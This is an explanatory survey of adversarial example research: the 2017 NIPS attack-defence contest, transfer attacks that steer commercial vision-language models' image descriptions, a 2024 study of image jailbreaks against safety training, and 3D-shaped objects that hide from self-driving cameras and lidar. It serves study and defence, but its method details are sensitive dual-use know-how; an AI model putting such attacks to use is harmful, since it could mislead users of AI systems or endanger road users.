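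With Inception v3 as the only surrogate and ε at 16/255, ten rounds without momentum fooled three other undefended networks on 16% to 23% of pictures. FGSM fooled them on 25% to 28%, and ten rounds with momentum on 36% to 49%. More rounds would not have helped much. In a test with a ResNet-50 surrogate, *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extended the momentum attack from 10 rounds to 300, and its success rate against Inception v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

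TSAIL used its time to attack more surrogates instead. Its untargeted entry ran ten rounds against eight networks, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. It averaged their logits, giving seven networks equal weight and the eighth a quarter as much. Averaging logits had fooled held-out networks about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than Liu and colleagues' method of averaging probabilities.

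All eight networks were available to download, and Sharma and colleagues write that the team chose them mainly because defenders were likely to use them. The contest therefore only partly tested transfer to unknown models. TSAIL's own defence, for example, contained two of the eight.

### Speed against strength

The table lists the five best untargeted attacks and the organizers' FGSM baseline, which came 44th. The third column gives each attack's success rate against the defence that resisted it best.

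| Attack | Average score | Against its most resistant defence | Median seconds per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (momentum) | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
| Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
| iwiwi (attack network) | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
| toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |
| FGSM baseline | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 |

Iwiwi's attack took 4.5 times as long as FGSM and scored 42 points higher. The winner took 5.6 times as long as iwiwi's attack and scored just over one point higher, so an attacker short of time would choose iwiwi's program. It was still far from live speed on this hardware. It took 76 seconds per 100 pictures, or about 1.3 pictures a second, while a camera may take 30. These are throughput figures, so the delay per picture may have been longer than 0.76 seconds.

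### How the fourth-placed attack saved time

Iwiwi, a team from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, trained a neural network to produce the perturbation directly. During training, the attack network altered a picture, eight classifiers labelled the result, and the gradient of their summed losses updated the attack network's parameters, whereas an ordinary attack would have used it to update the picture. The network had a separate output for each whole-number value of ε from 4 to 16, because a perturbation that works well at 16 is not just a larger version of one that works at 4.

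The team's entry in the contest report describes "gradient hints": the attack network received, along with the picture, the gradient from one adversarially trained classifier. The instructions with the code, iwiwi's *nips17 adversarial attack*, tell users to download that classifier. The program therefore needed one forward and one backward pass through a classifier, then one forward pass through the attack network. The winner needed 80 forward and 80 backward passes, ten for each of eight classifiers. Akiba, in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, credits the program's speed to its computing only forwards, while nearly all its rivals ran forward and backward passes repeatedly. This explanation omits the one backward pass needed for the gradient.

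The hints probably also explain why the program was slower than FGSM. It had to compute a gradient, as FGSM does, and then run an attack network that was larger than the classifiers. Most of the computation took place beforehand, during training on 128 graphics processors.

The network smoothed away fine texture in the pictures and added a pattern like the edges of jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers labelled the result "jigsaw puzzle", although the attack wasn't aiming for that label. An alarm that relies on disagreement between models would miss such pictures. But the mistake was predictable, which made it easy to correct. Sharma and colleagues later built a defence that used its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", and its accuracy against this kind of attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%. They could do this only because they knew which attack was coming.

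Offline work became more of an advantage when attacks had less time to run. The contest's 2018 sequel, CAAD, allowed one second per picture on a faster processor and set ε at 32/255. Sharma and colleagues had to cut the momentum attack from ten rounds to seven, and it placed seventh in a development round. They then took an attack network trained for an ε of 16/255, doubled its perturbations, and won the untargeted track. In their own tests, this attack fooled TSAIL's 2017 defence on 100% of pictures, compared with 69.9% for the momentum attack. Dong, Zhang and Yu, who describe their entry in *CAAD 2018* (2018), came second and had also trained an attack network. The larger ε must have helped, and doubling a perturbation is a crude method that suits only untargeted attacks.

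### From the average to all defences at once

The organizers did not measure how often a single picture fooled every defence, but their worst-case scores set an upper limit. At most 13.6% of the winner's pictures can have fooled all 105 defences, although its average score was 78.2%. For Sangxia's attack, which had the best worst-case score in the top five, the limit is 34.1%. The true figures may be zero, because we can't tell from the scores whether different defences withstood the attack on the same pictures.

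In the sequel, Sharma and colleagues tested their attack network against three classifiers and the two best defences of 2017. It failed on 0.1% of pictures against two of the five models and on none against the other three, so at least 99.8% of the pictures fooled all five. For the momentum attack, the same reasoning puts the share that fooled all five between 33% and 70%. Both attacks used twice the largest ε of 2017, and the attack network had been trained on some of the classifiers in the test.

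In 2017, Sangxia's attack had nearly the same average as the winner's but a much better worst case. It was the work of one entrant, Sangxia Huang, who distorted the picture slightly at random before computing each gradient, as if the viewing angle had changed. The fifth-placed attack also had a good worst case, and its code notes, *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*, describe smoothing the gradient across neighbouring pixels. TSAIL did neither. Perhaps both techniques keep a perturbation from depending on fine detail that a defence can easily destroy. A handful of entries can't establish this, but two later comparisons point the same way:

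- Huang's attack fooled two held-out adversarially trained networks on 62.8% and 58.1% of pictures. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, momentum fooled the same two networks on 37.6% and 40.3%, though with other pictures and surrogates.
- *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined momentum with random changes to the picture. Against three leading contest defences and three baseline models, the average success rate was 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's attack.

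Huang's attack usually fooled undefended networks within three or four rounds, so he dropped them from later rounds and spent the remaining time on the adversarially trained ones.

### Targeted attacks

TSAIL won the targeted track with an average score of 0.402, about twice the 0.200 of the organizers' best baseline. But every targeted attack scored 0 against its most resistant defence, so no targeted picture fooled all the defences.

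Even TSAIL's score of 0.402 is weak evidence about transfer, because it mostly reflects how well the team guessed which networks the defenders had used. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted experiments, so it attacked a few popular networks in the hope that defenders had built on them. It used two networks and 40 rounds when ε was below 8/255, and five networks and 20 rounds otherwise.

The time limit was part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues gave TSAIL's targeted attack 1,000 rounds, and it still produced the target label on only 0.5% of pictures for NASNet, a network outside the ensemble. When they randomly resized and padded the picture in each round, the success rate reached 71.5% after 1,000 rounds but only 0.9% after ten. Smoothing the gradient as well made the attack work in far fewer rounds, with success rates of 45.9% on NASNet in ten rounds and 62.0% on TSAIL's defence. A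 version of this attack won the targeted track of the sequel. It still almost never worked against two defences that degraded the picture more severely, with success rates of 0.15% and 0.10%, so success against all the models at once remained close to zero.

### The defenders' scores

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (denoiser) | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
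| iyswim (random resizing and padding) | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| erko (median filter) | 4 | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| Best baseline (an adversarially trained network) | 56 | 0.773 | 0.019 |

TSAIL's winning defence was a denoiser, a network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it before the picture reaches the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017). It removed much of the perturbation, but the classifier's layers amplified what was left. At ε = 16/255, accuracy on pictures made to fool that classifier was 13.8% with this denoiser and 14.4% without it.

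They then changed what the denoiser learned to match. For an original picture x and its denoised version x̂, training minimized

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where f is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The denoiser no longer had to restore the picture, as long as the classifier responded to it as it had to the original. Accuracy on the same adversarial pictures rose to 69.2%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only half a point. The cleaned pictures actually contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. For the contest, the team trained a denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' outputs. This took about half a second per picture, less than the other top-five defences needed.

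In these tests, the attacker did not know about the denoiser and computed attacks on the classifier alone. However, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) found that the denoiser was not robust to an *adaptive* attacker with full knowledge of it.

There were already signs of this weakness in the contest. One submitted attack cut the denoiser's accuracy to 11.8%, although no team could query the denoiser. Moraes's defence had an average 8 points lower, but it still labelled 53.6% of pictures correctly against the most damaging attack it faced. The average is the right measure if a defender meets the submitted attacks equally often. But a real attacker can try several programs and keep using the one that works. Against such an attacker, Moraes's defence was the best of the 107, although it placed 24th in the contest.

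## One image against several commercial vision-language models

Many defenders in the 2017 contest had built on networks that anyone could download, and the winning attackers guessed which ones. Attackers know much less about commercial vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. The makers of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude don't publish the parts that process pictures. The attacks in this section also send no trial pictures to the target model, so they depend entirely on transfer from public models.

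### How a picture becomes features

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide a typical vision-language model into three parts. The vision encoder splits the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each one. The projector converts the features into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then writes a reply based on the converted features and the prompt. For a picture I and a prompt T, the reply is

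y = L( M( f(I) ), T )

where f is the encoder, M the projector and L the language model.

An attacker without access to the victim model can still download an encoder that does a similar job. Attackers usually choose CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar features. Several open vision-language models use a version of CLIP as their encoder. To change a commercial model's reply, a perturbation computed on CLIP must alter the features that the victim's own encoder computes, and that change must then carry through the projector and the language model into the text.

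Attacking only the encoder is also faster. Zhang and colleagues measured about 28 seconds per picture for an attack that computed gradients through a whole vision-language model, and 6 to 10 seconds for four attacks on an encoder. These attacks are too slow for live video, but someone who uploads a file can compute them offline beforehand.

### Moving one picture towards another

For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a second picture that shows what the victim should report seeing. The attack then changes the first picture so that its features resemble those of the second. With k surrogate encoders it maximizes the average cosine between the two pictures' features,

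(1/k) · Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_target) )

while no pixel changes by more than ε. The language model plays no part in this calculation. The attacker relies on it to describe whatever the features represent. An untargeted attack pushes the features away from those of the original picture instead, as the 2023 attack on Bard did.

Success is harder to measure than with a classifier, because two different sentences can both describe a picture correctly. One method passes the reply and the target description through text encoders and measures how similar their features are. This score is never near zero in practice, so it must be compared with the score for unaltered pictures. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in *SGHA-Attack*, its replies to unaltered pictures averaged 0.31 against an unrelated target description, and their strongest attack raised the average to 0.61.

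The other method uses a judge model. Some researchers have a language model rate how similar two descriptions are, which can test a targeted attack. Others show a vision-language model the original picture and ask whether the victim model's description fits it, which can only establish that the description is wrong.

### The 2025 test on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) reported success rates above 90% on three OpenAI models. The team had first examined why earlier attacks failed. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained few recognizable details. The target models often detected something odd but described it only vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Such descriptions occurred in 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0, depending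 on the attack.

In each round, the attack crops a random part of the picture covering at least half of it, enlarges the crop to full size, and moves its features towards the target's. Over many rounds, details of the target end up in many places in the picture. Without cropping, the attack produced the highest similarity on the surrogate models but the lowest success on the victim models, probably because it fitted the surrogates too closely.

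The main test used 100 pictures from the 2017 contest's collection, an ε of 16/255 and 300 rounds. The surrogates were three equally weighted versions of CLIP. Each victim described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. As a second measure, they labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords and had GPT-4o check which keywords appeared in the victim's description.

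| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 20% | 6% |

This was a large advance on earlier methods. The best of them, AnyAttack, reached 42% on GPT-4o, and the combination of methods that had misled Bard in 2023 reached 9%.

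Models that reason at length before answering were no harder to fool than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after a vision component similar to the ordinary model's has already misread the image. If GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 have similar vision components, the attack's nearly identical success rates on them are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

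The attack's success depended heavily on the size of the changes. At an ε of 8/255, it succeeded on 82% of pictures against GPT-4o, 46% against Gemini 2.0 and 5% against Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

Success also depended on which surrogates the attacker had. Without the CLIP version ViT-g/14, it fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. The attack on Claude 3.5 relied on a different surrogate, ViT-B/32, which divides the picture into larger patches. Without that surrogate, success fell from 26% under the common settings to 3%. An attacker who can't test the result can't know in advance which surrogate will matter.

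### How much depends on the judge

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient, because the judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are not very similar. Descriptions of the same subject should score at least 0.5. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pictures, the success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5, 39.9% at 0.7 and 23.4% at 0.8. The headline figure of 95% therefore mostly measures how often the victim reports something related to the target. Unrelated descriptions rarely passed even the lenient test, though, since the weakest earlier attack succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time.

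The 1,000-picture test also changes the ranking for Claude 3.5. At the 0.3 threshold, the new attack succeeded on 19.4% of pictures and AnyAttack on 21.1%.

In February 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues developed their own targeted attack, SGHA-Attack, and tested the 2025 attack alongside it. Their measurements give a better idea of how much such rates depend on the test. SGHA-Attack starts from a target description instead of a target picture. An image generator draws several pictures from the description, and the attack moves the image's features towards a weighted mixture of the features of the five pictures that fit the description best. This makes the attack less dependent on the details of any one picture. The attack also compares features at several intermediate layers of the surrogate, whereas earlier methods compared only the final output.

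They tested commercial models on 100 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet photograph and a randomly chosen description, with GPT-4 as the judge. All figures in the table are targeted success rates.

| Attack, and who measured it | ε | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 attack, Li and colleagues | 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 2025 attack, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 16/255 | 47% | 45% | 7% |
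| SGHA-Attack, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 16/255 | 79% | 67% | 26% |
| 2025 attack, Li and colleagues | 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 2025 attack, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 8/255 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| SGHA-Attack, Wang, Luo and colleagues | 8/255 | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The same attack on GPT-4o scores 95% in one paper and 47% in the other. A stricter judge alone could explain that difference, because 47% lies between the first group's rates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. At the smaller ε, a stricter judge seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 82% and 4%. The second group used only 100 rounds there, but in the first group's tests at the larger ε, going from 100 to 300 rounds improved the results on Gemini and Claude by only about 10%. The pictures and targets also differed, and a random caption paired with a random photograph may be a harder target. Neither paper's figures can be taken as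 the attack's success rate on GPT-4o without a test that changes one of these factors at a time.

The second group's ranking is more trustworthy because the group tested both attacks on the same pictures with the same judge. SGHA-Attack did better on all three models. At the larger ε it also used the 2025 attack's random cropping, so its 79% comes from both methods together.

Untargeted attacks succeeded much more easily, as they do against classifiers. At 16/255, SGHA-Attack made GPT-4o misdescribe 97% of pictures, Gemini 2.0 89% and Claude 3.5 67%. Claude's resistance in these tests was mostly to being steered toward a chosen description.

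### Untargeted attacks and a 2026 model

The Grounding-Driven Attack of Zhang and colleagues aims only to make the victim model describe a picture incorrectly. The researchers noticed that different encoders respond to different regions of the same picture, so a perturbation can land where the victim pays little attention. When they masked the regions that match the words of a caption, the victim's description lost far more content than when they masked the same number of patches at random. Their attack therefore finds the regions that match a caption of the picture and concentrates the changes there.

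For the commercial models, they used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and randomly varied the picture during the attack. With a reported ε of 8/255, the judge rejected 80.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions, 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 81.7% of GPT-5.4's. The best rival attack reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%. GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, was no harder to fool than GPT-4o, which is about two years older. These rates don't measure whether anyone could steer GPT-5.4 towards a chosen description.

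Most of this success comes from the additional surrogates and the random variation. With one surrogate and no variation, the same attack fooled GPT-4o on 16.6% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 12.4%. The researchers added both at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

In these tests, ε is an average limit across pixels rather than the usual limit on each one, and the attack allows larger changes in regions scored as more relevant. With the default settings, a pixel three times as relevant as the average may change by about 21/255, and an irrelevant one by only 1.6/255. By standard measures of image quality, the resulting pictures are about as close to the originals as those from rival attacks. But the rival attacks had to keep the change to every pixel within 8/255, which matters when comparing the results. The table shows the effect on three open models.

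| Victim | Best rival (VT-Attack) | Grounding-Driven Attack, same limit for every pixel | Grounding-Driven Attack, uneven limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Most of the advantage disappears under the usual limit. Attacking the important regions still has support, but mainly as a way to allocate a fixed total of changes.

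The judge is another source of error. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 examples to four judge models. Pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of the examples, and all four gave the same verdict on 82. Differences of a few points between attacks may therefore depend on the choice of judge. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between judges is not the same as agreement with people.

Models also make mistakes on unaltered pictures, so not every error on an altered picture comes from the attack. In a classification task with ten categories, GPT-4o was wrong on 2.2% of unaltered pictures and 32.0% of altered ones, so the attack caused nearly all those errors. When the task was to answer questions about text in pictures, the rates were 19.4% and 43.0%, so almost half the errors would have happened anyway. The researchers give no such baseline for descriptions or for their medical example, in which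 GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of 100 altered chest X-rays. They count every misdiagnosis as a success for the attack, although the four diagnoses are hard to tell apart even on unaltered X-rays.

### Do the victims share the attacker's encoder?

With open models, researchers can check how much a matching encoder helps. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with four different surrogates, one at a time:

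| Surrogate | Wrong descriptions from LLaVA |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own encoder) | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 19.6% |

SigLIP learned from captioned pictures, as CLIP did, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. The low rate for DINOv2 suggests that similar training matters as well as similar design, though one encoder of each kind is too few to be sure.

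SGHA-Attack gave similar evidence at an ε of 8/255. It produced the target description on 94.7% of pictures for BLIP-2, 95.7% for InstructBLIP and 95.6% for MiniGPT-4. These models all use the same encoder but connect it to a language model in different ways, and BLIP-2 has a different language model from the other two. Wang, Luo and colleagues give separate settings for each size of encoder, so they apparently attacked each open model through a matching encoder. On commercial models, whose encoders are unknown, the attack's success rate was only 3% to 20% at the same ε.

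However, a matching encoder does not guarantee success. The Grounding-Driven Attack fooled OpenFlamingo on 99.8% of pictures and LLaVA on 55.4%, although the two models have the same encoder. OpenFlamingo was probably easier to fool because it is a weak model, which misclassified more than half of the unaltered pictures in the ten-category task.

Nobody outside the companies knows which encoders the commercial models use or whether they match the surrogates. The high rates on OpenAI's models could mean that their encoder resembles CLIP, or that a different encoder learned similar features from similar data. Claude's lower rates could come from its encoder, its training, or the way it resizes pictures.

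Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, studied why attacks weaken when the surrogate and victim differ. They computed perturbations on a real picture, on random noise, and on the average of all pictures in a collection, then added each perturbation to a real picture. Even those computed on noise fooled the surrogate, although noise contains no objects whose features the attack could disrupt. These perturbations transferred reasonably well to another version of CLIP but lost much more of their effect on two models with a different design. Part of any attack therefore exploits biases of the surrogate that are unrelated to the picture.

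Their attack, published in June 2026, tries to remove that part. It computes one gradient for the real picture and another for a nearly meaningless one, then subtracts the part of the first that points in the same direction as the second. If the gradients were (3, 1) and (1, 0), the corrected gradient would be (0, 1). The attack is untargeted and also replaces a word in the accompanying text, so the attacker has to control both the picture and the text. It directly addresses the weakness seen with DINOv2, but it can remove the surrogate's biases only to the extent that a meaningless picture reveals them.

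### Why image attacks on safety training did not transfer

These results seem to contradict a large study from 2024. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They looked for pictures that would make a model comply with harmful requests that its safety training should lead it to refuse. Every picture worked on the model it was made for, and almost none worked on any other. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference. (Attacks on chat models can also use text alone, and some of those have transferred from open models to commercial ones.)

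The researchers then gradually made transfer easier. They tested models with the same initial parameters and overlapping training data, using Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful the replies were. The attack raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the related models, compared with 87.5% on the attacked one. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image made for the model after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. The attack transferred strongly only when they attacked eight models very similar to the target, and even then it failed against a model trained in two stages instead of one.

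One body of work measures wrong descriptions, and the other measures harmful compliance. A wrong description only requires the encoder's features to represent something else, since the language model can then work normally. For harmful compliance, the language model itself has to behave abnormally, and a single image had to cause this for many different requests.

The methods also differ. Schaeffer and colleagues computed gradients through the entire model, so their pictures could exploit quirks of one projector and one language model, while the attacks on commercial models used only encoders. This probably explains why a shared encoder helped the attacks on commercial models but not those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Any language model trained with an encoder will associate features resembling those of a real cat picture with "cat", but features tuned to disrupt one language model need not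 affect another. The failure with two-stage training supports this explanation. As the researchers describe them, both kinds of training adjust the projector and the language model but not the encoder, so the two models would compute the same features from the picture and the attack would have to be failing after that point.

Some evidence suggests that the method matters even when the goal stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older attack that computes gradients through all of BLIP-2 and aims only for a wrong description. It fooled BLIP-2 on 84.4% of pictures, but LLaVA on only 28.4% and InternVL3 on only 23.0%. Their own attack on an encoder fooled those last two models more often, although it also used a different surrogate.

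So the results don't directly conflict. However, the 2024 result doesn't show that commercial models are safe from transferred pictures, and the 2025 and 2026 results don't show that a picture can overcome the models' safety training. Testing both goals with the same surrogates and victims would show how much of the difference comes from the goal, but none of these studies did so. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible.

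### One picture against all the models

Only the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues directly reports whether one picture worked on every model in a set. They formed three groups of eight models and, with white-box access to every model, made one picture for each group. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group, including on requests not used in the attack, but this all-at-once success did not extend to models outside the group. Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one.

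The papers on commercial models report a separate attack success rate for each model. If every model received the same altered pictures, those rates still set limits on the share that fooled all of them.

| Attack | Models | Share that fooled all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, targeted | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o1 | 84–94% |
| Li and colleagues, targeted | The same three and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62–78% |
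| Li and colleagues, targeted | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 | 0–26% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, targeted | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | 0–26% |
| Zhang and colleagues, untargeted | GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29–67% |

The third row uses the 26% result for Claude 3.5 under the common settings, because the 29% in the main results came from images made with a step size chosen for Claude. The first two rows use the lenient threshold of 0.3.

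One picture could thus mislead several models from one company, and in most cases Gemini as well. Claude 3.5 was harder to mislead, so at most 26 of the 100 pictures in either targeted test could have made all three companies' models report the same false content. This limit applies to models from 2024 and early 2025 and to surrogates that happened to work poorly against Claude. A single surrogate strongly affected the success rate against Claude, which suggests that a better-chosen set could raise it.

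## One object against a vehicle's camera and lidar together

The vision-language models in the previous section all receive the same picture, so the attacker has only one file to alter. A self-driving car has several kinds of sensor, and a change that affects one may not affect the others. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that developers combine lidar with cameras because a camera captures colour and texture but judges depth poorly, while lidar measures depth but not colour or texture. Engineers call this combination sensor fusion.

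Many researchers also regarded fusion as a defence. They assumed that an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once, so a well-designed system can always rely on one that still works. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with a single object on the road.

No earlier attack method was known to work on both sensors. Stickers change an object's colour, which barely affects lidar, and nobody had shown that lasers aimed at a lidar also fool the networks that process camera images. The researchers therefore changed only the object's shape, which affects both sensors because it determines where the laser pulses land and how the object looks in the image.

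### The joint objective

The attack starts with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves the corner points of its surface. For an original shape S and an altered shape S′, it minimizes

E[ L_detect( t(S′) ) + λ · L_surface(S′, S) ]

while no coordinate of any corner point moves by more than ε. Here ε is a length, 2 centimetres in the main tests. The average E runs over random shifts and rotations t, so that the object works from more than one position. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the surface smooth enough to print.

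The driving systems in the study process camera and lidar data in separate networks, then combine the two results using fixed rules. Such rules have no useful gradient, so the researchers left them out of the calculation. They defined the detection loss as

L_detect = c_camera + c_lidar

where each c is a network's confidence that the object is there. If neither network reports the object, no rule for combining their reports can bring it back.

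This sum, like an average over image classifiers, can fall substantially while one network still detects the object. But Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so their figures are all-at-once success rates.

### Parts of the system without usable gradients

The attacker needs to know how each small change in shape affects each network's confidence. The researchers simulated the camera image and lidar scan with rendering methods that also supply gradients.

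The step after the lidar scan was harder. Lidar networks often divide space into cells and work with summaries of each cell, such as how many points it contains and how high they are. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the count unchanged, but the count jumps when the point crosses a cell boundary. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attack cannot use it to decide how to move the point.

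Cao and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing membership with a smooth one. In one dimension, for a cell of width 1 centred at m and a point at u, the membership is

w = ½ − ½ · tanh( μ · ( |u − m| − ½ ) )

This value is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, with a smooth slope at the boundary. μ sets how steep the slope is. In three dimensions, the membership is the product of the three values.

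A simpler formula, 1 − |u − m|, also has a gradient but is much less accurate. In the researchers' example, a point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of its cell in the three directions. The simple formula gives it a membership of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5, although the point is inside the cell. The steeper formula gives nearly 1. A very steep slope would bring back the original problem, because the gradient would vanish away from the boundary. The attack's success depended more on μ than on any other setting.

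Using gradients made the attack much more successful. With a traffic cone, it succeeded against Apollo's newest networks in all 100 test scenes. A genetic algorithm, which tries many shapes without using gradients, succeeded in 9% of scenes after twice as many trials. Random dents of about the same size succeeded in 8%.

### Results in simulation

The researchers took their networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. They combined two lidar networks with two camera networks and inserted each object digitally into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. They chose scenes in which the system always detected the unaltered object, and they assumed white-box access.

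| Lidar network | Camera network | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 97% |

Against Apollo's newest networks, the cone's success rate fell to 93% at an ε of 1 centimetre and 76% at half a centimetre. At distances from 5 to 35 metres, the cone went undetected by both networks about 96% of the time. Without the random shifts and rotations, the rate was about 80%.

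Toy cars made for one combination of networks fooled the other combinations about 75% of the time on average. This overstates how well the attack would transfer to an unknown system. There are only two networks of each kind, so two of the three other combinations always share a network with the one the toy car was made for.

The team also tested the whole Apollo system in a driving simulator, with the car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. The runs differed only slightly, so they are closer to one scenario repeated many times than to 100 separate tests.

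### Results with printed objects

The team had a test vehicle only early in the project, and its one full-size experiment tested lidar alone. The team printed an altered cube 75 centimetres wide and drove around it. Apollo's older lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size.

To test both sensors, the researchers built a miniature road with a printed cone at about one-seventh scale, a real lidar and a phone camera. Both of Apollo's newest networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected the ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. With the older lidar network, the system missed the altered cone at 17 positions, but it also missed the ordinary cone at three of those. The camera network stayed the same, so this tests transfer only on the lidar side.

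A result of 18 out of 20 positions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The positions also corresponded to distances of only 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road, where even a slow car could no longer brake in time. The experiment shows that the effect persists when the object is printed and recorded by real sensors. For reasons of cost and safety, the researchers did not test whether a real car would miss the cone throughout its approach.

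An attacker does all the computation for such an object before the car arrives, so none has to happen in real time. As the car moves, its view of the object changes, and the object has to work in all of these views.

### When a network does the fusing

Cao and colleagues left open whether their attack would work on systems that fuse the sensors' data inside a neural network. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tested two such detectors, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion. They inserted a traffic cone digitally into recorded drives and optimized a separate white-box attack for each detector. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in a previously detected cone fell below 0.3.

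| Attack | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 method, shape only | 72.5% | 3.0% |
| AdvMTO, colour only | 100% | 22.9% |
| AdvMTO, shape only | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| AdvMTO, colour and shape | 100% | 80.7% |

The first row comes from the team's own version of the 2021 attack, which had to find one shape for all scenes. Cao and colleagues appear to have computed a separate shape for each scene, which is easier, so the 3.0% is weak evidence that learned fusion resists the original attack. AdvMTO could move the surface by up to 10 centimetres and change colours by up to 40% of their range. The last row is better evidence that learned fusion can fail when an attacker uses both colour and shape, though only in simulation.

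Cui and colleagues then gave each detector data from the altered cone through one sensor and data from the ordinary cone through the other. When only the camera data came from the altered cone, DeepInteraction's average confidence dropped from 0.54 to 0.05. BEVFusion relied more on lidar. Its confidence dropped from 0.44 to 0.37 in the same test, and to 0.24 when only the lidar data came from the altered cone.

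An attack that defeats fusion through one sensor undermines the case for fusion more than an attack on all sensors does. The system could rely on the intact sensor, but ordinary training doesn't make a network learn to do so. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked camera-lidar fusion through the camera alone. Lidar can also be the weak point. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Hallyburton and colleagues used false laser returns to compromise all eight perception algorithms they tested, including some that also used a camera.

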